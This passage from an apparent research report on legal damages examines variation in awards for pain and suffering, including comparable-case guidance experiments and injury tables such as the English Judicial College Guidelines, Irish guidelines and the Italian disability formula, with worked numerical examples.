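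None of these studies measured damages for pain or distress, so they can't show how much occasion noise such awards contain. They do suggest giving each judge in a noise audit the files in a different random order. If all the judges read the files in the same order, an order effect will influence them in the same direction and the audit may miss it. With different orders, though, any order effect will appear as disagreement between judges.

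### Beliefs about who suffers most

Irrelevant facts about the claimant can also distort an award. *Noneconomic Tort Damages and Biased Beliefs About Vulnerability to Harm* (Sommers and Cheek, 2026) describes experiments in which people judged the same harm to be less severe when it happened to a poorer person. Participants assumed, for example, that a paper cut hurts a rich person more, and that bullying does more harm to a five-year-old from a rich family. Sommers and Cheek call this "thick skin bias" and argue that, if anything, the reverse is true, because people with low incomes often lack resources that would help them recover.

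These experiments measured how severe people thought a harm was, not how much money they would award for it. But if judges share the belief, it will influence their ratings of severity before they think about money. Suppose that every judge rates an injury at five out of ten for a wealthy claimant and four for a poor one, and that the court awards £10,000 a point. The wealthy claimant will get £50,000 and the poor one £40,000, whichever judge hears the case. The awards would have no noise, but the formula would reproduce the same unfair difference every time.

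Evidence from real awards is limited, though the Taiwanese judges discussed earlier did not award more to injured people with higher incomes. Researchers could test this more directly by giving judges files that differ only in the claimant's income or occupation, and asking them to rate the severity of the suffering as well as set an award. They could then see whether judges think poorer claimants suffer less, and whether that belief lowers the award.

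## Does seeing awards in similar cases reduce the variation?

Comparable-case guidance means telling whoever sets an award what courts have awarded in similar cases, while leaving them free to choose any sum. In experiments with mock jurors, it usually made awards more consistent, especially when the past awards were close together. The result was much less clear in an experiment with judges in Ohio.

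### Supplying the missing reference point

Sanders (2006), in *Why Do Proposals Designed to Control Variability in General Damages*, describes asking his law students how much money would compensate parents for the death of an eighteen-year-old daughter. The answers are "all over the map", because the students have nothing to start from. Past awards give them a starting point and make the task easier, because they can judge whether a loss is more or less serious than losses courts have already valued instead of having to value it from scratch.

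Suppose three judges would award £20,000, £40,000 and £90,000 for the same injury. The average is £50,000 and the standard deviation is about £29,400. If they learn that similar claimants got £50,000 on average, and each moves halfway towards that figure, they will award £35,000, £45,000 and £70,000. The average stays the same and the standard deviation falls by half. Real judges would not all move equally far, so the average could shift and the standard deviation might not fall by exactly half.

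Some American judges want courts to consider awards in similar cases. In *Jutzi-Johnson v United States* (2001), an appeal against an award made by a judge without a jury, the appeal judge Richard Posner complained that most courts treat awards for pain and suffering as a "standardless, unguided exercise of discretion". He thought that whoever sets the sum should be told about similar awards, as is routine in England, and that trial judges should list the awards they considered comparable in their written decisions. Rachlinski and colleagues note that in 2008 the same appeal court reversed an award for the loss of a family member's companionship because the trial judge had not considered similar cases.

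### Four ways to present past awards

The seven awards in the earlier example ran from £20,000 to £85,000. Suppose they are past awards for one type of injury, and a court wants to show them to the next judge.

The court could give only the average, £40,000. This is simple, but it doesn't show how much the seven awards differed, and one generous award has raised the average. A range would show the variation. The court could give the full range, or leave out the extremes and give £25,000 to £45,000. But different judges may be drawn to different ends of the range.

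The court could also describe several cases, with the injury and the award in each. Only this form lets the judge compare the injuries, but three or four cases may happen to be unusual. Finally, the court could show the full distribution, for example as a chart of how many awards fell into each band. The judge would then see that the £85,000 award stands alone. Wissler and colleagues proposed showing juries both the past cases and the distribution of awards in them. The experiments below tested averages, ranges and examples, but not a full distribution.

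### An early test on mock jurors

In 1997, Michael Saks and colleagues compared several forms of guidance for mock jurors, who set damages for pain and suffering after injuries of low, medium or high severity. One group had no guidance. Four others learned, respectively, the average award in similar cases, the range that contained 80% of awards, both of these, or four example awards. A sixth group learned only that the law capped awards at a certain amount.

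Gastwirth, Gel and Miao (2009) summarise the effect on spread in *The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances on Statistical Theory*. Awards for minor injuries varied most among jurors who knew about the cap, and awards for severe injuries varied most among jurors who had no guidance or knew only the average. In *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering*, Bavli and Mozer report that the range, the range with the average, and the examples all reduced variation while changing the size of awards little or not at all. The cap sometimes increased both the variation and the size.

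A cap doesn't indicate what a minor injury is worth, so one juror may ignore it while another takes it as a sign that courts award large sums. But part of the extra variation may reflect larger awards, because Saks and colleagues used Levene's test, which measures spread in dollars rather than in proportion to the size of the awards.

The poor result for the average alone is harder to explain. Perhaps jurors who think a severe injury is worse than the typical one do not know how far above the average to go, and a range would show them. The groups were also small, with the published statistics implying about twenty awards per group for the minor injuries, so the ranking of the different forms of guidance is less certain than the result for guidance in general.

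More recent experiments support the idea that people need help with the numbers in particular. *Guiding Jurors' Damage Award Decisions*, by Hans, Reed and colleagues, reports three experiments in which a total of 1,064 students and online workers decided how much to award a claimant for a mild or severe concussion. Some participants heard the claimant's lawyer describe a scale of severity in words, some heard the lawyer attach dollar amounts, and some heard both. In all three experiments, the dollar amounts reduced variation in awards for the severe concussion. They did not improve vertical equity, since participants already gave more for the severe concussion without any help. The amounts came from a lawyer rather than from past cases, but they served the same purpose.

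### A trial with 8,000 people

Bavli and Mozer studied what happens when a court picks the wrong cases for comparison. They recruited about 5,500 people online for their main experiment and 2,500 for a follow-up. Some participants set punitive damages against a car manufacturer that had concealed faulty airbags. The others decided how much to award Emma, a twenty-nine-year-old mother who developed a rare cancer because a company dumped waste in a river. After surgery, chemotherapy and a year of pain, she was unlikely to live another six months.

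Most participants also saw awards in "similar" cases, given as an average, a range or a list of five. The researchers had created these awards from the answers of 400 people in a pilot study, whose median award for Emma was $2 million. Some sets of awards centred on $2 million and others on only $1 million, as if the court had chosen much less serious cases. Some sets were narrow, such as $1.12 million to $4.7 million, while others ran from $200,000 to $15 million. The researchers told participants they could use the numbers as guidance or ignore them.

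Guidance had its clearest effect on extreme awards. Without it, 4.1% of people gave Emma at least $100 million, compared with 1.3% of those who had guidance. In the airbag case, the share of awards of at least $50 million fell from 5.2% to 0.9%.

The effect on ordinary awards depended on how far apart the past awards were. Without guidance, the middle half of awards for Emma ran from $50,000 to $5 million. Widely spread past awards could widen this range. It was about $8 million wider among people who saw the wide sets centred on $2 million than among those who saw the narrow ones. This makes sense because a person who hears that similar claimants got anything from $200,000 to $15 million has good reason to think $12 million is a normal award. The follow-up used past awards that were closer together, and the middle half narrowed in every version of both cases.

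Guidance centred on $2 million did not change the median award, but it raised the average of the logarithms, which gives more weight to low awards than an ordinary average does. This is most likely because guidance lifted some of the very low awards as well as removing some very high ones. As expected, people awarded less when the past awards were centred too low and, in the follow-up, more when they were centred three times too high. Sets of past awards with a narrow range pulled awards further than sets with a wide range. That is sensible if the cases are well chosen, since past awards that agree are better evidence of the usual amount, but if the cases are badly chosen, a narrow set distorts awards the most.

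Unlike Saks and colleagues, Bavli and Mozer generally found no significant difference between the effects of averages, ranges and lists. If anything, an average narrowed the spread of the middle half of awards more than the other forms did, perhaps because people who see a single number don't know that the awards behind it varied.

### When the guidance is wrong but the awards are "more accurate"

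Bavli and Mozer conclude that guidance from past awards makes new awards more accurate, even when the past cases are not really comparable. They measure accuracy by mean squared error, which is squared bias plus squared noise. They treat the typical award made without guidance as the correct one, which they say is a convenient assumption and not a claim that such awards are right.

Wrong guidance can pass this test, as the example of the three judges from the start of this section shows. Suppose the correct award is £50,000, but the court tells them that similar claimants got £100,000. If each moves halfway, they will award £60,000, £70,000 and £95,000. In thousands of pounds, the mean squared error was 866.7 without guidance, all of it noise. With the wrong guidance, squared noise falls to 216.7 and squared bias rises from zero to 625, for a total of 841.7. The awards count as slightly more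 accurate, although the average award is now 50% too high.

Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a party has one case or many. For a claimant with a single case, an award that misses the correct amount by £25,000 is equally wrong whether the cause is noise or bias. An insurer that pays hundreds of claims would hardly notice the noise, but the bias would make it pay 50% more in total. Bavli and Mozer reply that courts should care about an award's distance from the correct amount and not about the cause, except for bias based on something like race or sex. They would prefer awards between $5 million and $6 million to awards between zero and $10 million, even if the correct sum were $5 million. Their argument is persuasive when the bias is that small, but less so when a careless choice of cases halves everyone's compensation.

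The measure also gives great weight to extreme awards. Of the 244 people who compensated Emma without guidance, ten awarded at least $100 million. The main analysis capped awards at $100 million, but these ten still account for about 80% of the group's mean squared error. Much of the measured gain could therefore come from preventing a few extreme awards, but not all of it. When the researchers capped awards for Emma at $10 million, narrow guidance still improved accuracy, even when it centred on the wrong amount. With that cap, wide guidance centred on the right amount no longer had a significant effect on the standard deviation.

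Participants earned 20 to 30 cents, read a single paragraph about the case and decided alone. Judges would rarely award $100 million, so guidance would have fewer absurd awards to prevent. Participants also saw only the amounts of past awards and not the facts behind them, so they could not tell when a past case was less serious than Emma's. A judge who could read about the past cases might discount the unsuitable ones.

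Juries would probably need guidance even though their members discuss the case. Diamond, Saks and Landsman (1998), in *Juror Judgments about Liability and Damages*, paid 1,042 people from the Chicago area to watch a two-and-a-half-hour video of a trial about a plasterer with lung disease. Most then deliberated in juries of six. The relative spread of awards for pain and suffering was 179% among individual jurors and 146% among juries, so juries still disagreed widely about the same trial.

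### The test on judges

Rachlinski and colleagues gave 242 Ohio judges the case of a thirty-one-year-old teacher whose dominant right arm was amputated after a delivery driver sideswiped his car. He could no longer play catch with his son, and his pupils sometimes ridiculed him. The delivery company admitted liability and the parties had settled his financial losses, so the judges had to value only his pain and suffering and the loss of the arm. The judges had served for an average of fourteen years, and 226 of them named a sum.

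The researchers were mainly interested in whether past awards protect judges from anchors. In every version the teacher mentioned a television show in which "a victim like me" had won damages. A third of the judges heard that the victim got $150,000, a third heard $10 million and a third heard no amount. Half of each group also read that the case reminded them of a newspaper article about three awards that Ohio courts had upheld on appeal:

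- $214,000 for the loss of a thumb
- $1.05 million for crippling back pain and an amputated leg
- $11 million for a twenty-four-year-old left quadriplegic with severe brain damage

In the table below, the middle half of awards lies between the lower and upper quartiles. The last column shows the upper quartile divided by the lower one, a measure of relative spread.

| Television award | Past awards | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Ratio |
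|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No amount | Not shown | $325,000 | $750,000 | $1,250,000 | 3.8 |
| No amount | Shown | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 | 3.3 |
| $150,000 | Not shown | $225,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 | 3.3 |
| $150,000 | Shown | $500,000 | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | 2.0 |
| $10 million | Not shown | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | 4.0 |
| $10 million | Shown | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | 4.0 |

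The first two rows are the simplest test of guidance, because those judges heard no television figure. Seeing past awards raised the median by a third and nearly doubled the width of the middle half, from $925,000 to $1.75 million, so the judges disagreed more in dollars. Whether they disagreed more relative to the size of the awards depends on the measure. The ratio of the upper quartile to the lower fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.3, but the width of the middle half rose from 123% of the median to 175%.

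The other rows are inconclusive. Seeing past awards made judges who had heard the low television figure clearly more consistent, but didn't change the quartiles or the median for those who had heard the high one. Each group had only 34 to 42 judges, so a few unusual answers could shift a quartile noticeably. The researchers also tested for changes in the size of awards, not in their spread.

Past awards also gave only partial protection against anchors. Depending on the television figure, the median ranged from $500,000 to $1 million without past awards and from $750,000 to $1 million with them. The high figure no longer affected the median, but only because past awards alone had already raised it to $1 million, in effect acting as an anchor themselves. Rachlinski and colleagues call the attempt "at best, only partly successful" and suggest that courts would have to choose and present such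 information more carefully.

### Why three examples may not have been enough

The largest of the three past awards was more than fifty times the smallest. The teacher's injury is clearly worse than losing a thumb and clearly less serious than quadriplegia with brain damage, so the useful comparison is with the claimant who lost a leg and had crippling back pain. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether the teacher or this claimant was worse off. A judge who thought the teacher's injury less serious would award somewhat under $1.05 million, while one who thought it worse could choose almost anything between that and $11 million, the next award up.

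The results fit this explanation. Among judges who heard no television figure, the lower quartile rose to $750,000, so three-quarters of them awarded at least that much, and the upper quartile doubled. The examples seem to have given judges a firmer idea of the minimum but not of the maximum. Widely spread past awards had a similar effect on the middle half of awards for Emma.

Each example was also a single award, and so subject to noise. The $1.05 million might have come from an unusually generous jury, and nothing in the file would have shown this. Ten awards for the loss of an arm would have been far more informative than one each for a thumb, a leg and a catastrophic injury.

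Judges may also gain less than mock jurors from seeing similar cases, because they already know something about awards. But irrelevant numbers still influenced the judges in this and earlier experiments, despite that knowledge. Roughly remembering what other claimants got may help less than seeing a good set of similar cases. Researchers could test this by giving one group of judges several closely matched cases and another group none, then comparing the spread of their awards for several injuries.

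### Which cases are similar?

Somebody has to choose the cases, and apparently similar ones can have very different awards. Sanders gives figures from the Florida and Kansas City verdicts mentioned earlier for one category of severity, serious permanent injuries such as the loss of a limb, an eye or a kidney. A quarter of the awards for pain and suffering were $9,000 or less, and another quarter were $598,000 or more. A court that drew examples from the whole category would give judges a very wide range of awards. A court that used only close matches, such as men in their thirties who had lost the right arm, might find only two cases.

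Bavli and Mozer therefore advise courts to balance how closely the past cases match the new one, how varied they are, and how many there are. They suggest that the parties propose cases and the judge make the final selection. Each side will propose awards that help it, but the other side can object. A summary of the facts with each award would let the person setting the sum judge how similar the cases are. This procedure takes time and money, which may be hard to justify for a small claim.

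Courts must also decide whether to count the original award or the revised one. In a Florida case that Sanders describes, a flight attendant blamed her sinus disease on passengers' cigarette smoke. The jury awarded $5.5 million for pain and suffering, and the trial judge cut it to $500,000. The choice of figure affects how much awards vary as well as how large they are. In a study of drowning cases, the original awards for suffering before death ranged from nothing to more than $137,000. After appeals, the range was $4,360 to $52,800.

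New York already requires judges who review a jury's award to ask whether it "deviates materially from what would be reasonable compensation", and judges answer this by looking at comparable cases. Hans and colleagues point out that it is unclear how judges select those cases or decide which similarities matter. If two judges choose different cases, guidance may only replace a disagreement about the sum with one about which cases are comparable. Hans and colleagues also worry that comparisons could reduce variation by pushing different cases towards the same award. That would seem to improve horizontal equity but would harm vertical equity.

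### Copying old mistakes

A more basic objection is that guidance based on past awards relies on the same awards whose arbitrariness it is supposed to correct. Mark Geistfeld, a legal scholar, warned in 1995 that courts might treat like cases alike only in the sense that "all involve inappropriate damages awards". Peter Schuck had similarly criticized plans to build official tables from earlier awards. He thought the tables would "impound and then compound" past distortions.

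The objection is weaker against noise than against bias, because generous and strict awards largely cancel out when averaged. The average of a good-sized set of past awards is therefore much more reliable than any single award. If awards for an injury have a standard deviation of £20,000, the average of five will typically lie about £9,000 from the long-run average, and the average of twenty-five about £4,000. This works only if the judges decided independently.

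Once judges use earlier awards as guidance, they no longer decide independently. Suppose judges would normally award £40,000 for an injury, but the first published award is £80,000. If each later judge moves halfway from £40,000 towards the average of the earlier awards, the next three awards will be £60,000, £55,000 and £52,500. The effect of the first award shrinks, but the fourth claimant still gets £12,500 more because of it. The awards also get closer together, so later judges may think that courts have reached a firm consensus.

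As a safeguard, judges could write down a provisional sum before they see any past awards. Courts could then collect these sums as independent evidence of what judges think the injury is worth. Rachlinski and colleagues mention a similar proposal for criminal cases, where the judge would choose a tentative sentence before consulting the official guidelines.

Averaging past awards does not correct a bias they all share, such as a habit of awarding too little for psychological harm. Bavli and Mozer argue that guidance might still reduce unfair differences between groups, because it draws attention to the relevant facts. That could happen if the court selects cases by injury alone, since women and men with the same injury would then have the same comparison awards. But if the court also matches cases by the claimant's sex or income, guidance will preserve existing differences.

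Without guidance, awards would still have those biases and would also be noisier. If all awards are too low, making them erratic as well does not help claimants. A shared scale may also make the error easier to correct, because a higher court can increase many awards at once by raising the scale, as the Court of Appeal did for more serious injuries in *Heil*.

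## How do official tables and brackets set an amount?

Comparable-case guidance requires someone to choose past awards for each claim, whereas an official table groups injuries and sets a value for each group in advance, for all judges. The judge then decides where the claimant fits in the table. Some tables give a range of amounts for each described injury, while others calculate a sum starting from a percentage of disability. With both kinds, judges still make choices that can change an award by tens of thousands of pounds or euros.

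### Brackets with descriptions

The *Guidelines for the Assessment of General Damages in Personal Injury Cases* have summarised English awards since 1992. They are known as the Judicial College Guidelines, after the body that trains judges. According to Temple Garden Chambers' *Publication of the 18th edition of the Judicial College Guidelines* (2026), the latest edition appeared on 9 April 2026, and the working party behind it consists of a High Court judge, a master (a judge who mainly deals with cases before trial) and three barristers. The working party draws the amounts from past cases, and Scott (2026), in *Judicial College Guidelines (18th Edition)*, calls the book "a distillation of decided cases".

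Each bracket has an injury description, a lower amount and an upper amount. The bracket for tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) is £428,850 to £533,720, so the top is only 24% above the bottom. For epilepsy it is £72,440 to £198,320, and the top is nearly three times the bottom. Earlier editions had separate brackets for "grand mal" and "petit mal" epilepsy. The editors dropped those outdated terms and merged the brackets, and they admit that the result is "very wide" and may need refining. Scott expects lawyers to argue harder about where a claimant falls within it, based on how well medication works, whether the claimant loses consciousness, and how the epilepsy affects work and social life.

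Folan, Allchorne and Fuller (2026) point out in *18th edition of Judicial College Guidelines published* that the Guidelines do not bind any court. The editors raised the figures by about 8% to match the Retail Prices Index up to August 2025. Folan and colleagues expect some lawyers to ask for more to cover inflation since then. A judge may therefore have to decide how up to date the table is before using it.

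English law also has a binding tariff for whiplash injuries from road accidents. It covers injuries that last up to two years and fixes a sum according to how long the symptoms last. Scott gives about £3,000 for a seventeen-month injury under the tariff, whereas the Guidelines' bracket for a back injury of the same length is £5,750 to £10,420. It is unclear which applies if the accident worsened an existing back problem. The editors found only one decision on the point, a 2024 ruling by a district judge that the tariff did not apply. Using the Guidelines instead of the tariff could by itself double or even triple the award.

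Ireland's Personal Injuries Guidelines also use brackets but have more legal force. The Judicial Council, to which all Irish judges belong, adopts them under the *Judicial Council Act 2019*. Judges must take them into account and give reasons for any departure. The guidelines bind the Injuries Resolution Board, a public body that assesses claims to keep them out of court.

In 2025 the Judicial Council approved a 16.7% increase, but the justice minister decided not to ask parliament for the approval it needed, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PI guidelines to be reviewed every five years* (2026). The Irish Times' *Minister for Justice reportedly planning to ignore proposal to hike personal injury* (2025) reported that the minister's department warned that judges might start to exceed the old amounts while the board could not, which would make the same injury worth more in court than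 at the board. In January 2026 the government published an outline bill that would move reviews from every three years to every five. The bill would also let the Judicial Council reconsider amounts that parliament has not approved and require it to do research on damages, according to Carson McDowell (2026), a law firm. The original amounts still applied in March 2026.

### Points and percentages

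Italy and Spain measure an injury by a percentage of permanent disability instead of a description. A medical expert usually proposes the percentage, and a formula converts it into money.

Until recently, Italian courts relied mostly on tables that a group of legal practitioners in Milan had drawn up. A national table for disabilities of 10% to 100% took effect on 5 March 2025, under the Presidente della Repubblica's *Regolamento recante la tabella unica del valore pecuniario* (2025). (A separate statutory scheme covers lighter injuries.) The decree binds courts only for road accidents and medical errors after that date, and judges disagreed about what to do in other cases. In a claim over a road accident in 2021, the Milan court calculated that the Milan table would award €21,529.50 more than the national one for a disability of 35%. It estimated that tens of thousands of cases a year raised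 the same question.

In April 2026, Italy's highest civil court ruled that the national table is the preferred standard for serious injuries to health, whenever and however they happened (Corte di Cassazione, 2026). A judge who departs from it, even to use the Milan table, must point to quite exceptional circumstances in the case. Before this ruling, two claimants with the same disability could get different sums because their judges used different tables.

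The Italian calculation has five ingredients:

award = value of the first point × severity coefficient × percentage of disability × age coefficient × (1 + moral-damage coefficient)

The "first point" is the amount for a 1% disability before the adjustments. The government raises it every year with inflation. *Aggiornamento annuale degli importi per il risarcimento del danno biologico* (Ministero delle Imprese e del Made in Italy, 2026) sets it at €988.45 from April 2026.

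The coefficients used here come from the November 2024 draft decree of the Presidente della Repubblica (2024). The severity coefficient rises from 2.76 at a disability of 10% to 10.95 at 100%, so each point is worth more when the disability is worse. The award for a 20% disability is therefore about three times the award for a 10% disability. The age coefficient falls from 1 for a baby to 0.522 for someone aged 100, because an older person can expect to live with the injury for less time.

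The first four ingredients give the "biological damage", the harm to the person's health and ordinary activities. The last adds "moral damage", the claimant's inner suffering. The judge decides whether there was any and, if so, chooses the minimum, medium or maximum coefficient.

Spain's scheme, set out in a 2015 statute, also combines points for lasting injuries with the claimant's age. Courts must follow it in road accident cases, and judges often use it in other cases.

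### A Dutch scale on an English model

The Netherlands had no official scale when Augusteijn and colleagues studied awards to victims of sexual crimes. The Dutch Council for the Judiciary commissioned one from Hebly, Lindenbergh and colleagues, who explain in *De Rotterdamse schaal* (2025) how they built it. The demand for a scale came largely from the criminal courts, which now decide far more claims for non-pecuniary damages than the civil courts do. For serious injuries, criminal judges have sometimes awarded considerably more than any civil judge had.

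The researchers took most of their descriptions of injuries, and their relative values, from the English and Irish guidelines. They then used a conversion factor to adjust the amounts to what Dutch judges award. If Dutch awards were typically 60% of English ones, for example, a bracket of 20,000 to 30,000 would become 12,000 to 18,000. Each type of case has a range and a list of factors that affect the claimant's place within it.

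This method makes up for a shortage of Dutch awards for many injuries. But if Dutch judges think facial scars are worse, relative to broken legs, than English judges do, a general conversion factor will not reflect the difference. The researchers made some adjustments for the Dutch context, and they used Dutch judgments for harms that the foreign guidelines did not cover, including many that arise in criminal trials.

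The scale is advisory, and its makers present it as a description of existing awards. They leave judges to decide whether those awards are high enough, and also discuss turning the scale into a formal scheme that the courts would adopt and maintain.

### Distress without an injury

Medical percentages are no help when a claimant has suffered humiliation or fear but has no diagnosed condition. British employment tribunals, which hear claims about discrimination at work, use three "Vento bands" for injury to feelings, named after a Court of Appeal case of 2002. The presidents of the tribunals update them each year. Walker and Clarke (2026), in *Employment Tribunal awards for injury to feelings and psychiatric injury*, give these amounts for claims that reach a tribunal on or after 6 April 2026:

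| Band | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lower (less serious cases) | £1,300 to £12,600 |
| Middle (cases that do not merit the upper band) | £12,600 to £37,700 |
| Upper (the most serious cases) | £37,700 to £62,900, or more in the most exceptional cases |

The official descriptions of the bands are very short. Moore Barlow's *Vento bands update for 2026/2027*, a law firm's guide, adds that the lower band usually covers isolated incidents with a limited effect on the claimant, and the middle band repeated or significant discrimination with a substantial effect. These criteria can conflict. If a single insult leaves someone anxious for a year, one tribunal may choose the lower band because the incident was isolated, while another may choose the middle band because of the anxiety.

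The bands meet at their edges, so two tribunals that put a borderline claim in different bands might still award nearly the same sum, such as £12,000 and £13,000. The width of each band probably matters more. The top of the lower band is almost ten times its bottom, and tribunals have little official guidance on where to set an award within it.

Dutch courts have tried a more mechanical approach for residents of Groningen, where gas extraction has caused earthquakes for decades. UCALL's *Immaterial damages on the agenda of the 21th Annual Conference* (2022) describes a 2021 Dutch Supreme Court decision under which a court can presume that residents were harmed once their home has suffered physical damage twice. They then get at least €2,500, plus €1,250 for each further instance of damage, so five instances would bring at least €6,250. Judges have almost nothing to disagree about in setting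 this minimum, because it depends on the number of instances rather than on how afraid the residents were. But a terrified resident gets no more than a calm one without proving additional harm.

### One claimant under two systems

Suppose a forty-year-old woman develops epilepsy after a car accident. Medication prevents most of her seizures, but she can no longer drive and has given up singing in her choir.

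An English judge first has to classify the injury. The epilepsy bracket is the obvious choice, but the Guidelines' chapter on brain injury might suit her better if she also has serious memory problems. The epilepsy range is £72,440 to £198,320. A judge who places her a quarter of the way up will award £103,910, and one who places her halfway will award £135,380. The bracket doesn't specify how much weight to give the choir. Judges don't personalise the award in a separate stage, because the effects on her own life help decide her position in the range. Since the Guidelines are advisory, the judge could also award an amount outside the range.

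In Italy, the expert first has to put a percentage on her disability. Assume 30%, which is for illustration and not an official rating for epilepsy. The biological damage is then:

€988.45 × 5.39275 × 30 × 0.806 = about €128,900

At this percentage, the moral-damage coefficient is 0.347, 0.397 or 0.447. The medium coefficient brings the award to about €180,100. The table below shows how the award changes if the expert or the judge takes a different view.

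| Disability | No moral damage | Minimum | Medium | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | €95,700 | €127,100 | €131,900 | €136,700 |
| 30% | €128,900 | €173,600 | €180,100 | €186,500 |
| 35% | €165,900 | €226,100 | €234,400 | €242,700 |

Once the judge accepts that the claimant suffered moral damage, at a disability of 30% the choice between the minimum and the maximum changes the award by only 7%. The disability percentage matters far more. Raising it from 25% to 35% increases the medium award by 78%, because it adds points and makes each point worth more. The two sides disagreed by that much in the Milan case, where the claimant put his disability at 35% and the insurer put it at 25%.

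The Italian formula therefore removes most disagreement about what a given disability is worth, but it magnifies disagreement about how disabled the claimant is. Much of that disagreement will be between doctors. If a court's experts differ in how strictly they rate injuries, awards will be noisy even when every judge applies the formula correctly.

In Italy, personalisation is a separate step. The table already covers the ordinary effects of a disability on daily life, so a judge may increase the amount only for unusual ones, within a legal limit. The Milan claimant asked for the maximum increase under the Milan table, partly because his injuries affected his amateur sport, and the insurer argued for none. For the woman with epilepsy, a 10% increase in the award for biological damage would add about €12,900. Judges might disagree about whether losing the choir is an ordinary effect of epilepsy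 or an unusual one.

Italy also compensates claimants separately for the period before their condition stabilises, at €57.64 for each day of total disability. Sixty such days come to €3,458. The judge then adds 30% to 60% for moral damage, bringing the total to between €4,496 and €5,533.

In this example, the English judge can choose any amount within a bracket that spans £125,880, while the Italian judge has little choice once the percentage is fixed. The amounts do not show which country is more generous, because the Italian result depends on the assumed percentage.

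### Several injuries at once

Most tables set an amount for each injury separately, but accidents often cause several injuries. Adding the amounts can compensate the claimant twice for the same pain or the same months off work.

English judges add the amounts for each injury and then deduct something for the overlap, as the trial judge did in *Hassam v Rabot*, the whiplash and knee case discussed earlier. The UK Supreme Court approved this approach for claims that combine the whiplash tariff with other injuries, provided the total does not fall below what the claimant would have received for the other injuries alone. In *Hassam*, the knees alone were worth £2,500, so the judge could have chosen any total between that and the full sum of £3,890.

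Suppose the woman with epilepsy also had a back injury that healed after seventeen months. If the judge awarded £110,000 for the epilepsy, the back injury would add about £3,000 under the tariff or up to £10,420 under the Guidelines, before any deduction. The overlap hardly matters when one injury dominates the claim, but it matters much more when the injuries are similarly serious.

When a claimant has several injuries, Irish courts first value the most serious one, called the dominant injury, in full. They then add an "uplift" for the others, discounted for overlap. According to the law firm Kennedys' *Liability and PI 2024 in review* (2025), the court should also "reality check" the total by comparing it with the brackets for other injuries. If someone with several moderate injuries would get as much as someone who had lost a leg, the total is probably too high.

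The size of the discount varies a lot. Kennedys found discounts from 15% to 54.5% in decisions of the High Court and Court of Appeal. MHC's *Comparison of Formulas used by the Courts when Calculating General Damages*, a table from another law firm, sets out eight decisions from 2022 to 2024. These four include amounts for the lesser injuries and an explicit discount:

| Case | Dominant injury | Lesser injuries at full value | Discount | Total |
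|---|---|---|---|---|
| *McHugh v Ferol* (2023) | €60,000 | €65,000 | 50% | €92,500 |
| *Keogh v Byrne* (2024) | €55,000 | €45,000 | 33% | €85,000 |
| *O'Sullivan v Ryan* (2024) | €70,000 | €70,000 | 15% to 30%, depending on the injury | €123,500 |
| *Collins v Parm* (2024) | €35,000 | €30,000 | 33% | €55,000 |

Some of this variation is justified, because some injuries overlap more than others. In *O'Sullivan*, the judge took 30% off the sums for chest injuries and post-traumatic stress, but only 15% off the sum for a back injury that did not overlap with the leg injury in the same way. Still, a 50% discount, as in *McHugh*, would have reduced the total from €123,500 to €105,000. The other four decisions in MHC's table do not clearly break down the uplift, so a reader can't tell how the court allowed for overlap.

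Appeals offer a rare chance to see two courts value the same injuries. In *Zaganczyk v John Pettit*, a gas oven exploded and burned a woman at work. According to Dillon Eustace, another law firm, the parties agreed that post-traumatic stress was her dominant injury. The High Court awarded €90,000, which the Court of Appeal reduced to €60,000, made up of €35,000 for the dominant injury and €25,000 for her other injuries.

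The reduction in *Collins v Parm* was larger. According to Hayes Solicitors' *Clarifying Uplift*, the High Court awarded €55,000 for the claimant's psychological injury, without specifying which part of the Guidelines it had used, and €40,000 for her physical injuries. The Court of Appeal cut each award by €20,000, to €35,000 and €20,000, which reduced the total from €95,000 to €55,000. The courts therefore disagreed as much about the dominant injury as about the uplift. People mostly appeal against awards that look wrong, so these two cases probably exaggerate the usual disagreement between Irish judges. But they show that judges with the same guidelines and much the same evidence can reach very different totals.

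Spain's scheme has a formula for this step. If the more serious injury scores *M* points and the other *m*, the combined score is:

*M* + *m* × (100 − *M*) / 100

Injuries of 20 and 10 points therefore make 28 points, not 30, on the reasoning that the second injury can reduce only the health that the first has left. The formula doesn't account for whether the two injuries cause the same pain, but every judge who starts with the same scores gets the same result.

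In Italy, the medical expert normally gives one overall percentage for all the permanent injuries. Because each point is worth more at higher percentages, this can raise the total, whereas the English and Irish discounts lower it. For a forty-year-old, disabilities of 20% and 10% valued separately come to about €88,600 before moral damage. A single disability of 28% comes to about €115,100, which is 30% more.

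### What the tables leave open

Parziale's book *Breaking the Damages Lottery* (2026) examines whether such gaps are a general problem. It maps the guidelines and tables of fourteen EU countries, then studies Belgium, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden in depth. For these five, Parziale systematically reviewed court decisions, interviewed judges and others who set awards, and held focus groups with interested parties. He chose these countries because they are at the forefront of developing guidelines and use different methods, according to *Quest on equality in damages*, Maastricht University's profile of the project. The five countries' problems are therefore unlikely to come from neglect.

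Parziale found three weaknesses that recur across these legal traditions. The guidelines do not make clear how to set the baseline value, have no firm rules for concurrent injuries, and allow personalisation without specifying which factors justify it or how much each is worth. Maastricht University's *FullCompensation* adds that when instructions are unclear, adjudicators tend to rely on different factors and give them monetary values without a clear rationale.

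The Irish appeals fit this diagnosis well. So does the choir, which an English judge could weigh heavily or lightly and an Italian judge could treat as ordinary or exceptional. Parziale concludes that a table's design matters as well as its user's psychology. An irrelevant number can influence a judge most easily where the table gives no answer. For instance, a lawyer's demand can't change the Italian age coefficient, but it could influence the increase for personalisation.

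Interviews and focus groups are a good way to find out where adjudicators feel unsure and how they respond. They are less suited to measuring how much awards differ as a result, because the participants are not all deciding the same case. A noise audit could measure this by asking judges to record separately the classification, the position in the range, any personalisation and the allowance for overlap. The records could then show which step produced most of the disagreement. Parziale favours much stricter standardisation, with a stated sum for each personal factor, although a table can also make awards consistent by ignoring differences that matter to the people who were hurt.

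## Have tables, brackets and caps made awards more consistent?

A reform can reduce what insurers pay without making judges more consistent. Suppose three judges award £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000 for the same injury, and after a reform they award £6,000, £12,000 and £18,000. The average has fallen by 40%, and so has the standard deviation, from about £8,200 to £4,900. But the highest award is still three times the lowest, and the standard deviation is still about 41% of the average.

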